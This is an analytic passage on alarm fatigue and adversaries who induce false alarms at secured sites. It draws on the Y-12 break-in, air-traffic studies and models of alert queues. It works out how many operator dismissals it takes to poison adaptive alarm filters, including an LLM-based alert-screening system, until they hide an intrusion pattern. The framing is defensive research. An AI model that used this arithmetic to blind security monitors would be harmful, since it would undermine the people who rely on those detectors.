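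### From scheduled alarms to an adversary's

In all of these experiments the researchers scheduled the alarms, and no opponent reacted to what participants did. Participants learned, or already knew, how reliable a system was in general. The experiments therefore model ordinary alarm fatigue well, which builds up over months, but they do not explain how a handful of induced alarms could change how guards respond in one night. Five extra alarms would raise a yearly total of 3,650 by about 0.14 per cent, which no operator would notice.

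The adversary must therefore rely on the guard drawing a narrower conclusion, that this particular sensor is faulty tonight. The guard in Athens seems to have reasoned this way, since he gave up on one alarm but still answered another. The chemical-plant experiments could not have detected such reasoning, because a guard who decides that a sensor has broken is relying on a pattern. Manzey and colleagues presented true and false alarms in random order, which made it very unlikely that students could guess from patterns.

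How reasonable is the inference? Some invented numbers help. Suppose that a cluster of alarms from one zone has a 90 per cent chance of being a fault, a 9 per cent chance of being weather or animals, and a 1 per cent chance of being an adversary who is probing the site. A guard checks and finds nothing. That is certain to happen if the cause is a fault and, for simplicity, also if it is weather or an animal that has gone. If somebody is probing, the guard has a 20 per cent chance of finding a sign of it, and so finds nothing 80 per cent of the time. Multiplying each starting chance by the chance of an empty check, and dividing by the total of 0.998, gives the updated chances:

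| Cause | Before the check | Chance of finding nothing | Product | After an empty check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 90% | 1.0 | 0.900 | 90.2% |
| Weather or animals | 9% | 1.0 | 0.090 | 9.0% |
| Probing | 1% | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

A fault is still by far the best guess. But the chance of probing, at 0.8 per cent, is about thirty times the 1 in 3,650 for an ordinary alarm at the hypothetical site. The cluster caused this increase, and the empty check removes only a fifth of it. A guard who returns from the fence feeling reassured has given the search too much weight. If the search had an 80 per cent chance of finding a prober, an empty result would cut the chance of probing to 0.2 per cent, still about seven times the ordinary level.

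The guard would learn more from testing the sensor than from another search of the same kind. Suppose a faulty sensor passes a test 1 time in 10, because the fault comes and goes, and a working sensor always passes. If this sensor passes, the chance of a fault drops to about 48 per cent and the chance of probing rises to about 4.3 per cent, more than 150 times the ordinary level. Until somebody tests the sensor, the guard is only guessing that it is broken, though the guess is probably correct.

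Speed and colleagues suggest also using the pattern of alarms in space and time as evidence. They expect weather to produce scattered alarms, an animal a wandering path, and an attacker a path towards something valuable. A display that showed how recent each alarm was could make these patterns easier to see. It would help less against an adversary who stays in one place and sets off the same sensor repeatedly, because that pattern looks most like a fault. The researchers say that one error an operator can make is to believe that all alarms are nuisance or false alarms, and they acknowledge that an intruder may try to deceive the system.

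What the guard should do depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on the most likely cause. With a 0.8 per cent chance of probing, the same rule as before favours treating the zone as under threat if a missed intrusion is more than about 124 times as bad as a wasted precaution, which it almost certainly is at a nuclear site. A guard who correctly believes that the sensor is probably faulty and calls a technician therefore still has good reason to keep someone watching that stretch of fence until the technician has finished.

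## Records and models of working alarm stations

Participants in an experiment face a few dozen or a few hundred alarms, but guards at a real site may work with the same unreliable sensors for years, alongside broken cameras, staff cuts and maintenance crews who arrive unannounced. Investigators' reports and records of real alarms give some idea of how people cope with these conditions, and mathematical models estimate how the conditions affect a site's chances of stopping an intruder.

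### The Y-12 break-in

Early on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear activists cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. They reached the building that holds its bomb-grade uranium, defaced it, and hit an outside wall with a hammer. The plant belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE), which planned to spend about $150 million on the plant's security that year. The department's inspector general opened an inquiry within days and published its report, *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), a month later.

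The intruders set off many alarms in a multi-layered sensor system along the fence, according to a federal official's letter reported by the local news site Oak Ridge Today. The guard force knew at once about several alarms around the building, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer at a post just inside the building, next to the point of entry, checked the zone with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose. The camera showed the intruders breaking through, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the gun port or viewing glass. The officer who eventually drove to the scene saw nobody until the intruders walked up to the vehicle and surrendered.

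A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, rated its cameras as critical equipment, but Y-12 did not, so repairs there could wait. Officers starting a shift received no list of broken equipment, and often found out only when they tried to use it. When a device failed, the site relied on "compensatory measures", such as sending an officer to look each time an alarm sounded there. A senior security official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the DOE responsible for the weapons plants, told the inquiry that overuse of these measures, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. The two problems probably made each other worse, because without a working camera someone had to go to the fence to check on every fox that an operator could otherwise have dismissed in seconds.

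Other accounts put more weight on the false alarms. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reported that a DOE security review listed high false alarm rates among the causes of the breach, along with camera outages and the guards' improper response. The Center for Public Integrity's *Audit shows security gaps persist at nuclear weapons complex* states that staff had learned to ignore the sensors because of persistent false alarms, many of them from wildlife. But the inspector general's report doesn't give the alarm rate for that stretch of fence or figures for how officers had responded on earlier nights, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure false alarms explain. Officers who heard the hammering also took it for maintenance work, and said that crews often appeared in the dark without warning. NNSA questioned this, and the inquiry could not settle the matter.

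Nobody had deliberately triggered the earlier alarms at Y-12, and the activists set off theirs by breaking in. The case shows the condition that an adversary would want to create, and that an expensively guarded site can reach that condition without an adversary's help. It does not show how many induced alarms would bring a well-run site to the same point. It also shows that a good result on a sensor test can reveal little about this danger. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, a DOE assessment had found that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general did not disagree, but pointed out that the assessment had covered only the alarm system.

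### An upgrade that added alarms

Y-12 was already replacing its alarm system when the activists broke in. The new system, Argus, was more sensitive, but to stay within budget the site connected it to the old sensors and wiring cabinets. False and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 per cent when Argus came into use, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). The changeover began around the end of 2011, so guards may have been dealing with some of the extra alarms before the break-in.

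The auditors also analysed alarms from May 2012 to July 2014. In an average month, more than 35 per cent of the alarms that operators received, assessed and closed were false or nuisance alarms. The auditors did not explain what the rest were, but they probably included equipment tests and authorised people opening alarmed doors. Y-12 did not have intruders every day, so the positive predictive value (the share of alarms caused by real intrusions) was far below 65 per cent.

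Y-12's own account was more positive. A guest columnist writing for the site reported in Oak Ridge Today's *Y-12 wants to have best security in nation's nuclear weapons enterprise* (2013) that its false and nuisance alarm rates had "improved dramatically". Both accounts could be true, because a single average over 27 months would not show a sharp fall partway through, and the auditors accept that the site took steps to reduce the rate after the break-in. However, operators told the auditors that repeated nuisance alarms distracted them from their work. The auditors warned that this could damage morale and breed complacency, but they did not measure either effect.

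A review commissioned by Y-12 estimated that meeting all of the site's security needs, including fully installing Argus, would cost about $300 million, although NNSA considered the true cost unknown. In the meantime, Y-12 paid for extra staff to make up for the system's shortcomings. Nuisance alarms can thus persist for years even when a site's managers know about them and want to remove them.

### Air traffic controllers

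Y-12 is a single case, and investigators examined it because it was a failure. A fairer test would compare many alarms at several workplaces, including those where nothing went wrong. Air traffic control comes closest to providing such a test. Its radar systems raise a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to pass closer together than the rules allow, and they record what the aircraft do next.

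Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close together. They found that 47 per cent of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more missing or delayed responses to true ones, or more cases of aircraft coming too close together. The researchers concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent. They also found that controllers often responded before the alert sounded.

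That last finding probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory, where participants often had only the alarm to go on. A controller watches the traffic continuously and has the alert as a backup. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), examined 607 conflict alerts. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67 per cent of the time. At facilities handling aircraft between airports, 62 per cent of conflict alerts received no response, and none of those cases led to an operational error. A researcher who counted only responses after the alert would have wrongly concluded that these controllers were careless.

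Operators at an alarm station rarely see an intruder before the sensor does, because hardly anyone watches an empty fence that closely. The alarm is their main reason to look, and they lose that reason if they distrust it.

The alerts in the 2009 study were also quite reliable by the standards of perimeter security. About 53 per cent were true, well above the level at which responses slowed in the experiment by Getty and others, so the field result may not contradict the laboratory one. Allendoerfer and colleagues used a broader definition of nuisance, which included alerts that were technically correct but gave the controller no useful information, and estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts met it. They warned that so many could desensitize controllers, though their data did not show this happening. Comparing five facilities is also a weak test, since differences in traffic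 or training could hide a modest effect.

Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African upper airspace over 11 months and found that 313 were false. Most occurred when the system plotted a single aircraft twice and warned of a collision between the aircraft and its duplicate. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they analysed these alerts before acknowledging them, while 7 simply inhibited them because there were so many.

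No incident resulted, but only two alerts in 11 months were true, so there was little opportunity for one, and the controllers had other, accurate warnings of conflicts. The survey also relied on self-reports. Even so, about a quarter of these professionals had given up on an alarm that was almost always wrong. Their situation is much closer to that of guards at a perimeter fence than the American result is.

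### Sandia's queueing model

Standard assessments of a site's security multiply the chance that a sensor detects an intruder by the chance that an operator assesses the alarm correctly. They usually assume that the operator assesses every alarm at once. Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, set out instead to model an operator who is sometimes busy and sometimes distrusts the alarms.

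Their starting point was an earlier model that places fences and sensors on an imaginary site 400 metres square, with a target in the middle. It examines the paths an intruder could take and finds the one with the lowest probability of interruption, meaning the chance that guards arrive before a detected intruder reaches the target. To the guards' travel time, the new model adds the time that an alarm spends waiting for an operator and the time the operator spends on it:

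time per alarm = assessment time + switching time + trust delay

The trust delay is the extra time a distrustful operator takes to react. Waiting time comes from an M/G/k queueing model, in which alarms arrive at random and independently of one another (M), the time each one takes can follow any distribution (G), and *k* operators handle them in order of arrival.

The researchers had no performance data from real alarm operators, so they used assumed values. Assessing an alarm takes 45 seconds, and switching to it from another task takes 1 second. The trust delay is zero up to 960 alarms a day, 10 seconds between 960 and 1,920, and 20 seconds above that. Guards need about 70 seconds to respond. Each sensor produces between 1 and 10 alarms a day, with more sensitive sensors producing more, and the site can employ up to five operators.

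For one operator, the average wait before assessment begins is approximately

wait = (1 + C²) ÷ 2 × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × time per alarm

where ρ is the fraction of the day that alarms fill, and C, set at 0.1, measures how much assessment times vary. Putting the notional values into this formula shows how a small hesitation grows:

| Alarms a day | Average wait without distrust | Average wait with a 10-second trust delay |
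|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 1,250 | 46 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 1,500 | 92 seconds | 16.5 minutes |

The wait grows so fast because every extra second spent on one alarm also delays all the alarms behind it. A single operator who trusts the alarms can handle at most about 1,880 a day (86,400 seconds divided by 46). The 10-second delay from distrust lowers this limit to about 1,540. If alarms keep arriving faster than that, the queue never clears, and guards hear of an intruder too late to do anything.

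Bandlow and colleagues tested a site with 272 sensors, which produced between 272 and 2,720 alarms a day depending on their sensitivity. At the highest sensitivity, the chance of interruption with one operator was zero, with or without distrust. Two operators could cope without the 20-second trust delay, but their chance of interruption fell sharply with it. Distrust made no difference to teams of three or more. More sensitive sensors can therefore make a site easier to enter when its alarm station is understaffed, and an analysis that ignores the operator would not show this.

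Operators' accuracy in assessing alarms also mattered. In a second comparison, a design with 184 sensors and two operators could reach an 80 per cent chance of interruption if the operators made no mistakes. If they assessed only 60 per cent of alarms correctly, that design could not reach the target, but one with 324 sensors and four operators could, at a ten-year cost of $105 million.

These limits are useful for planning staff numbers, but they have little to do with induced alarms. At the hypothetical site with ten alarms a day, assessment would occupy an operator for less than eight minutes a day, and a queue would hardly ever form. Five induced alarms in one night would not change that. They would also add no trust delay, because in the model, trust depends only on the total number of alarms. The model cannot represent what happened in Athens, where the guard lost confidence in one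 alarm after a few unexplained activations.

In the model, operators also eventually examine every alarm. Bandlow and colleagues planned to add operators who silence alarms without assessing them, as the officer at Y-12 did. This would do more damage than any trust delay in the model, because guards may still have time to respond after a 20-second hesitation, but a silenced alarm brings no response. The modelled intruder knows the site's defences perfectly but uses that knowledge only to choose a path, and never sets off an alarm to influence the operator.

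### Feints and planned inattention

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes an attacker who tries to influence the operator by producing many feints, harmless actions meant to trigger alerts, and hiding real attacks among them. The paper illustrates the danger with operators in a nuclear power plant's control room, but its numerical example concerns attacks on different layers of a computer system.

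In the model, each alert in a sequence comes from a feint or a real attack, with fixed probabilities. It carries a visible label, such as the part of the system it concerns, but the label does not reveal whether the attack is real. The sequence of labels is a semi-Markov process. In an ordinary Markov process, the next state depends only on the present one. A semi-Markov process also has random gaps between states, so the model can represent how quickly alerts arrive as well as their order.

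The operator can judge an alert real, judge it a feint, or leave it undecided. Judging correctly takes enough uninterrupted time, but each new alert pulls the operator away from the previous one. To prevent this, software can highlight only every second or third alert and make the others inconspicuous. The operator then has more time for each highlighted alert but never inspects the rest.

Suppose that an alert arrives every 30 seconds on average and takes a minute to judge. If the gaps are random, as in Huang and Zhu's example, and if a full minute always produces the right answer, the trade-off looks like this:

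| Alerts highlighted | Chance of having a full minute | Share of all alerts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Every one | 14% | 14% |
| Every second | 41% | 20% |
| Every third | 68% | 23% |
| Every fourth | 86% | 21% |

Ignoring two alerts in three gives the best result here, because the operator finishes more of the remaining inspections. Huang and Zhu found the same pattern when they measured risk by the costs of wrong and missing decisions. As the software hid more alerts, risk fell and then rose. They call this U-shaped pattern the law of rational risk-reduction inattention.

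They also report an exception to the law. If leaving an alert uninspected does much more harm than a correct decision does good, risk rises with every alert the software hides, and the operator should inspect as many as possible, however hastily. A nuclear site would normally fall under this exception, because an uninspected alert might signal a theft of nuclear material.

The benefit also depends on operators dropping one alert whenever another arrives. In the example above, an operator who finished each inspection before starting the next would judge nearly half of all alerts correctly, about twice as many as under the best highlighting scheme. The benefit also requires alerts to arrive very fast. At ten alarms a day and 45 seconds per assessment, the chance that a second alarm interrupts the first is about 0.5 per cent, so hiding every other alarm would leave half of them unseen to prevent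 a rare interruption.

The model is closer to alarm stacking than to the tactic in Athens, because its operator runs out of attention but never loses trust in a sensor. The attacker causes every alert in the model, and 40 per cent of the alerts in the numerical example are real attacks. At a perimeter fence, by contrast, a few induced alarms can blend in with the ordinary ones.

### What each alarm costs the intruder

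In Huang and Zhu's first model, feints cost the attacker nothing. Their follow-up, *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), gives feints a price. It also describes software that learns from operators' responses when to play down alerts, which cut the modelled risk by up to 20 per cent. In their example, a real attack costs the attacker 4 cents and a feint costs less. Sending alerts faster does more harm but raises the attacker's costs steeply, which they call the attacker's dilemma. On a fixed budget of $270 a day, more feints are always better for the attacker if a feint costs a tenth as much as a real attack, but roughly equal numbers of each work best if it costs half as much.

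These prices may suit a computer network, where an attacker could launch tens of thousands of feints a day from another country. An intruder at a fence usually has to be nearby, and the main drawback of triggering each alarm is the risk of capture. Neither Huang and Zhu nor Bandlow and colleagues include that risk, although it may be the main limit on the tactic.

A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that a guard checks every alarm and has a 20 per cent chance of catching the adversary each time. If the checks are independent, the adversary has a 33 per cent chance of getting through five alarms (0.8 multiplied by itself five times) and an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten. If capture simply ends the attempt, one more induced alarm is worthwhile only when

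(1 − chance of capture) × chance of success after the alarm > chance of success without it

With a 20 per cent risk of capture, the extra alarm has to raise the chance of success by more than a quarter, for example from 40 per cent to over 50. With a 1 per cent risk, the required increase is only about a hundredth. Any penalty for being caught would make the required increase larger.

The adversary's risk also falls as the tactic succeeds. If guards always check the first alarm but are half as likely to check each later alarm as the one before it, the adversary's chance of getting through five alarms is 66 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if guards check every alarm. Most of the risk then comes from the first two alarms. A site that keeps checking therefore gives itself another chance to catch the adversary that night and keeps the tactic risky, even when every search finds nothing.

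But real checks are unlikely to be independent. If the first search misses a hiding place, an identical second search will probably miss it too, as seems to have happened in Athens, and the adversary's risk then grows much more slowly than in these figures. A different kind of check, such as a second officer approaching from another side, would restore some of that risk. An intruder caught early may also face few consequences, because a person found outside a fence with no tools may look like an ordinary trespasser.

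The other drawback for the adversary is the record that each alarm leaves. Five induced alarms put five entries in a nuclear site's log, with times and a location, even if nobody sees the adversary. The entries could prompt a repair, an extra camera or a closer watch on that zone before the adversary is ready to enter, but only if somebody reads them together. Before the break-in at Y-12, contractor and federal officials received a daily report of all degraded equipment, but according to the inspector general, they never worked out the combined effect of the failures.

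## How a filter that learns from dismissals can be taught the wrong lesson

A person who looks at five unexplained alarms from the same zone together in a log might become suspicious. An adaptive filter also combines them, but it treats each dismissal as evidence that such alarms are harmless, so a run of deliberately triggered alarms makes it more likely to hide the next one.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* and found that developers of computer security filters often train them on analysts' past decisions. They warn that feeding those decisions back automatically could produce "suppression drift" and "attacker-controlled blind spots". But only nine of the studies had evidence from real security centres, and very few tested an adversary who adapts to the software.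 The argument that an adversary could exploit this feedback is therefore based mainly on how such filters work and on mathematical models of them.

### From alarm to suppression

When an event sets off a sensor, software gives the alarm a few scores, and alarms with similar scores form a pattern. An operator checks the alarm, sees nobody and dismisses it, and the system stores the label "harmless" with the scores. At its next update, the filter raises its estimate of how often this pattern is harmless. Once the estimate passes a cut-off, the filter stops showing operators alarms that fit the pattern.

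The filter can learn the wrong lesson even when every step works as designed. The operator found only that nobody had come in this time, but the stored label implies that alarms like this one don't signal an intruder. When a fox sets off the alarm, both statements are true. When an adversary sets it off and stays outside, the operator is still right that nobody came in, but the filter learns something false. More careful operators would not solve this problem, because they would also find that nobody had entered. The system also loses information if it stores "fox on camera" and "nothing found" under the same label, because a hidden adversary produces only the latter.

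*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system with such a loop, tested on alerts from a large company's security centre. A language model sorts the alerts by following written instructions, and the system revises the instructions when the model's verdicts differ from the analysts' decisions. As a safety rule, new instructions must catch every alert that analysts escalated in a set of 100 past alerts. This protects known threats, but an alert that analysts wrongly dismissed counts as harmless, so the system can hide similar alerts without breaking the rule. For one type of alert, only 8 of the 100 examples were labelled as threats, so the rule required the system to catch only those eight.

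The researchers acknowledge that the labels reflect only the company's own judgement. They also assume that no adversary has manipulated the training set. Even under that assumption, the safety rule did not fully hold for later alerts. For one of the four types, the system caught every threat in the training set but only 81 per cent of those in a later period.

### A filter that counts

A very simple filter is enough to show how many dismissals an adversary might need. Suppose that it keeps two totals for each pattern, one of harmless outcomes and one of real ones, and suppresses the pattern when at least 95 per cent of outcomes are harmless. If it starts with 2 of each, it suppresses the pattern after 36 dismissals, when 38 of 40 outcomes are harmless. If it starts with 2 harmless and 20 real outcomes, it needs 378. The general formula is

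dismissals needed = real outcomes × cut-off ÷ (1 − cut-off) − harmless outcomes at the start

At a cut-off of 95 per cent, each real outcome therefore offsets 19 dismissals. A stricter cut-off makes each one count for much more:

| Outcomes at the start | 95% cut-off | 99% cut-off | 99.9% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 harmless, 2 real | 36 | 196 | 1,996 |
| 2 harmless, 20 real | 378 | 1,978 | 19,978 |

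A filter with a 95 per cent cut-off hides patterns in which up to 1 alarm in 20 is real. That makes sense only if a missed intrusion is no more than 19 times as bad as a wasted response. A nuclear site would need a far stricter cut-off, but it would then wait longer for any benefit, because the filter would need thousands of dismissals before it could hide any pattern, even one caused by foxes.

Ordinary nuisance alarms can teach the filter to suppress a pattern even without an adversary. If harmless causes produce the pattern once a day, the filter that starts with 2 of each will suppress it in 36 days. Induced alarms matter most for patterns that harmless causes rarely produce, which should include patterns typical of a person at the fence.

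Alarms labelled "real" slow the process, but a site with almost no intrusions has to stage them. Suppose it stages one a week, and the resulting alarm has the same pattern as the induced ones. In the long run, the adversary needs more than 19 dismissals a week to bring the filter to its cut-off. At 19, the filter that started with 2 of each never reaches it. At 20 it takes 36 weeks, and at 25 it takes six.

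This protection depends on the staged intrusion resembling the induced alarms. If the two produce different scores, the filter adds the real outcome to another pattern's total, where it doesn't offset the dismissals. If only every second staged intrusion matches, the adversary needs just over 9.5 dismissals a week.

### Why no correction arrives

When the filter in the first example suppresses the pattern, its totals are 38 harmless and 2 real. One more real outcome would lower the harmless share to 93 per cent and make the pattern visible again. But if an intruder now sets off an alarm with this pattern, the filter hides it, so no operator labels it and the totals stay the same.

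A filter designed to count each hidden alarm as another harmless outcome would make the error worse. After 100 hidden alarms, the totals would be 138 harmless and 2 real, and reversing the suppression would take six more real outcomes instead of one.

Theorists call this kind of missing feedback the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the example behind the name, in which a learner in a packing plant judges apples by their appearance and finds out whether one is bad only by tasting it. Banks have the same problem with fraud, because they learn quickly whether a payment was genuine only if they investigate it. Similarly, an alarm filter gets feedback on an alarm only if it shows the alarm to an operator.

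A filter can still learn when some labels are missing. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules that is learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner always sees the right answer, is also learnable when it sees answers only for the apples it tastes. But this theory assumes that tasting always reveals the truth. An operator who checks a sample of hidden alarms may see another empty fence and again label an induced alarm harmless. Sampling therefore supplies the missing labels, but they may be wrong. The choice of sample matters too. *STRAL* (2026), a study of adaptive alert screening, notes that selectively sampled feedback may not represent the full stream of alerts.

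Suppression tends to last even when people write the exceptions by hand. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in specified circumstances. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long when the rule was the collection's only protection against an attack technique, so maintainers do not seem to have reviewed the riskiest ones first.

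Dhananjeyan and Kumaran think that each exclusion was probably reasonable when somebody added it. People add exclusions when they deal with a noisy rule, but nobody is responsible for removing them, and removing one requires knowing why it was added. An old exclusion may still be correct. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not count the attacks that exclusions hid, but they found that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 per cent of the exclusions based on file paths by choosing a suitable file name. Anyone can read these exclusions in a text file, but a learned suppression may exist only as numbers inside a model, where it is even easier to overlook.

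### How far each example can move a model

Most filters place alarms on a continuous scale of similarity instead of keeping a separate total for every pattern, so an example can also change how the filter treats slightly different alarms. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov analysed a simple model of this kind in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their detector represents each event as a point, takes the average of past normal points as its centre, and raises an alarm for any point farther than a fixed radius from the centre.

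The detector updates its centre with each new point it accepts as normal. An attacker who wants it to accept a particular point outside the radius can add points just inside the boundary, on the side facing the target. Each one pulls the centre a little closer to the target, until the target falls within the radius. Kloft and Laskov prove that this is the most efficient strategy for an attacker who knows the model and can add data but not alter existing data.

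The speed depends on the detector's memory. If it gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/*n*, as though it always remembered *n* points, each attack point moves the centre by at most 1/*n* of the radius. After *i* attack points, the shift *D*, measured in radii, is at most

D = i ÷ n

If the detector starts with *n* points and never forgets any, each new point counts for less than the one before, and the limit becomes

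D ≤ ln(1 + i ÷ n), so that i ≥ n × (eᴰ − 1)

For a detector with *n* = 1,000, and with no ordinary data arriving in the meantime, the attacker needs roughly this many points:

| Shift needed, in radii | Fixed memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | 197 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,720 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,100 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 147,400 |

Unlimited memory makes large shifts far harder for an attacker to achieve but hardly affects small ones. Small shifts matter because all 20 types of web attack in Kloft and Laskov's data were within about 0.18 radii of the boundary. Unlimited memory also makes the detector slow to adjust to genuine changes, which it is updated to keep up with.

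An attacker usually supplies only part of the data, and this imposes a stronger limit. Suppose that a fraction ν of the points come from the attacker and the rest are ordinary points scattered around the original centre. The farther the centre moves, the harder the ordinary points pull it back. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D, so on average the shift never exceeds

D = ν ÷ (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 10 per cent of the data can move the centre by at most 0.11 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by one radius takes half of the data. These limits hold if the detector accepts every ordinary point, although some would fall outside the radius as the centre moved. In a more realistic version, the detector stops learning and returns to a safe state if its false positive rate exceeds a set limit. If that limit is 0.5 per cent and the attacker supplies 5 per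 cent of the data, the greatest average shift is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than the 0.053 radii in the simpler version.

### Why dismissals weaken these limits

The 2012 journal version of Kloft and Laskov's paper makes explicit that this detector learns only from points it already accepts as normal, which keeps every step small. A filter that learns from dismissals trains on points outside the boundary, because those are the points that raise alarms. Once an operator dismisses an alarm, the point that triggered it enters the training data, so the adversary no longer has to approach the target gradually.

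Suppose that every induced alarm has exactly the scores of the planned intrusion, three radii outside the boundary, and that operators dismiss them all. By the same arithmetic, a detector with unlimited memory that started with 1,000 points would accept the intrusion after 3,000 dismissals instead of about 19,100 attack points. With fixed memory, it would take about 1,390 dismissals instead of 3,000 attack points. The steep rise in the number of points an attacker needs, which made unlimited memory attractive, disappears because it depended on the detector learning only from points inside its boundary.

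The limit on the adversary's share of the data still holds under these assumptions. If ordinary data keep arriving around the original centre, the adversary has to supply three-quarters of all the data before the detector accepts this intrusion, the same share that Kloft and Laskov's attacker would need. The counting filter has no such protection, because ordinary harmless alarms with the same pattern add to the adversary's dismissals. Hiding one pattern also doesn't cause extra alarms elsewhere, so checking the false positive rate would not reveal the attack.

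Learning from dismissals does add one obstacle that Kloft and Laskov's attacker doesn't face. A person looks at each alarm before the filter learns from it, so an adversary at a fence has to get every alarm dismissed until the filter starts suppressing them.

### When the filter updates

A frozen filter does not learn from dismissals, so an adversary cannot teach it to hide a new pattern by setting off alarms. The adversary can still look for a pattern the filter already hides, and the filter does not adapt when the site changes. *STRAL* measures this trade-off by running frozen and adapting screeners on the same events and counting the detections that adaptation gains and loses.

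A filter that updates continuously responds soonest. In the counting example with 2 outcomes of each kind, one induced alarm a night would lead to suppression on night 36, if nothing else produced the pattern. If the filter retrained every 30 days on all past outcomes, the adversary would have to wait until day 60, because only 32 of 34 outcomes would be harmless after 30 days. Periodic retraining mainly delays suppression, but it also lets staff examine the new labels before the filter uses them.

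Discarding old outcomes can matter more than how often the filter retrains. Suppose that at each retraining it returns to its starting totals of 2 and 2 and adds only the outcomes from the last 30 days. One induced alarm a night would never lead to suppression, because the harmless share would stop at 94 per cent. Two a night would lead to suppression at the first retraining. Operators would then label no alarms with that pattern during the next month, so at the following retraining the totals would return to 2 and 2 and the alarms would reappear. If the filter kept its old outcomes, the suppression would be permanent.

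Forgetting old outcomes can erase the evidence of real intrusions. If an alarm pattern has 80 harmless and 20 real outcomes, with the real ones spread evenly through the record, a filter that never forgets needs 300 more dismissals before 95 per cent of the outcomes count as harmless. A filter that keeps only the latest 100 outcomes needs about 75, because 15 of the real outcomes drop out as new ones arrive. Chen and colleagues retrained on the latest alerts because old labels can become wrong, for example when a company has since blocked a malicious address. Labels from staged intrusions don't go out of date in the same way, so a filter could keep them while discarding old dismissals.

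### One sensor or the whole site

A filter can learn separately for each sensor or pool the outcomes from the whole site. At a site with ten zones, each starting with 2 harmless and 2 real outcomes, a filter for one zone needs 36 dismissals to suppress a pattern. A pooled filter starts with 20 of each and needs 360. But the pooled filter also receives ordinary dismissals ten times as fast, so its advantage is smaller for patterns that harmless causes often produce.

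Suppose again that a detector like Kloft and Laskov's learns from dismissals, and that the induced alarms have the same scores as the planned intrusion. An adversary who adds one alarm a night to a zone that has one ordinary event a day could eventually make that zone's model accept an intrusion up to one radius outside its original boundary. If the model learned from ten such zones, one added alarm a night could make it accept an intrusion only up to a tenth of a radius outside.

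Pooling makes the filter harder to corrupt but increases the damage if an adversary succeeds, because the suppression then applies to all ten zones. An adversary could also trigger alarms around the whole perimeter so that no single zone had a suspicious run. With separate filters, the adversary would have to trigger the alarms in the zone they planned to enter. Those alarms would be easier to notice, and the damage would be limited to that zone.

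### A deceived operator and a dishonest one

Researchers often distinguish attackers who can change the labels in training data from those who can only add examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *BEBP*, consider labels difficult to change in practice, so they study an attacker who adds examples each time a network-intrusion detector retrains. Induced alarms blur this distinction because the attacker only adds examples, but an honest operator then gives them the wrong label.

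A dishonest operator can teach the filter the wrong lesson directly, without anyone going near the fence. The insider can dismiss alarms that an honest colleague would escalate, and can see how the filter responds. But the insider handles only some of the alarms, whereas an outsider who stays out of sight can mislead operators on every shift. If the insider handles a quarter of the alarms and dismisses every one with a certain pattern, colleagues must already be dismissing 93 per cent of theirs for the overall dismissal rate for that pattern to reach 95 per cent.

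An insider's dismissals may stand out from those of colleagues, and a second person who reviews the same video may disagree with them. Operators deceived by an induced alarm, however, will agree with one another, because they all see the same empty fence. Checking whether operators agree therefore gives some protection against a dishonest colleague but very little against induced alarms.

Standard accuracy tests may miss the damage in both cases. In *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, a short article from Sandia, Kegelmeyer (2017) reversed some of the labels in 500 training examples from product inspections. When he chose them at random, almost 200 had to be wrong before accuracy on new data fell noticeably. When he reversed the labels of whole groups of similar examples, 100 wrong labels cut accuracy on new data to about 60 per cent, while a test on the training data still showed about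 90. An insider who always dismisses one kind of alarm, or honest operators who repeatedly dismiss the same induced pattern, would create this sort of concentrated error. If the test data contain the same wrong labels, the filter will be scored as correct when it hides those alarms.

### What the adversary has to know

In mathematical models, the attacker often knows a great deal about the detector. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker has exact knowledge of it throughout the attack, partly because a network attacker may be able to record the traffic the detector learns from. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), a study of detectors for industrial control systems, also assumes that the attacker knows the model's internal settings and retraining schedule. These assumptions are sensible for a designer who doesn't want security to depend on secrecy, but they probably overstate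 what an outsider at a fence would know.

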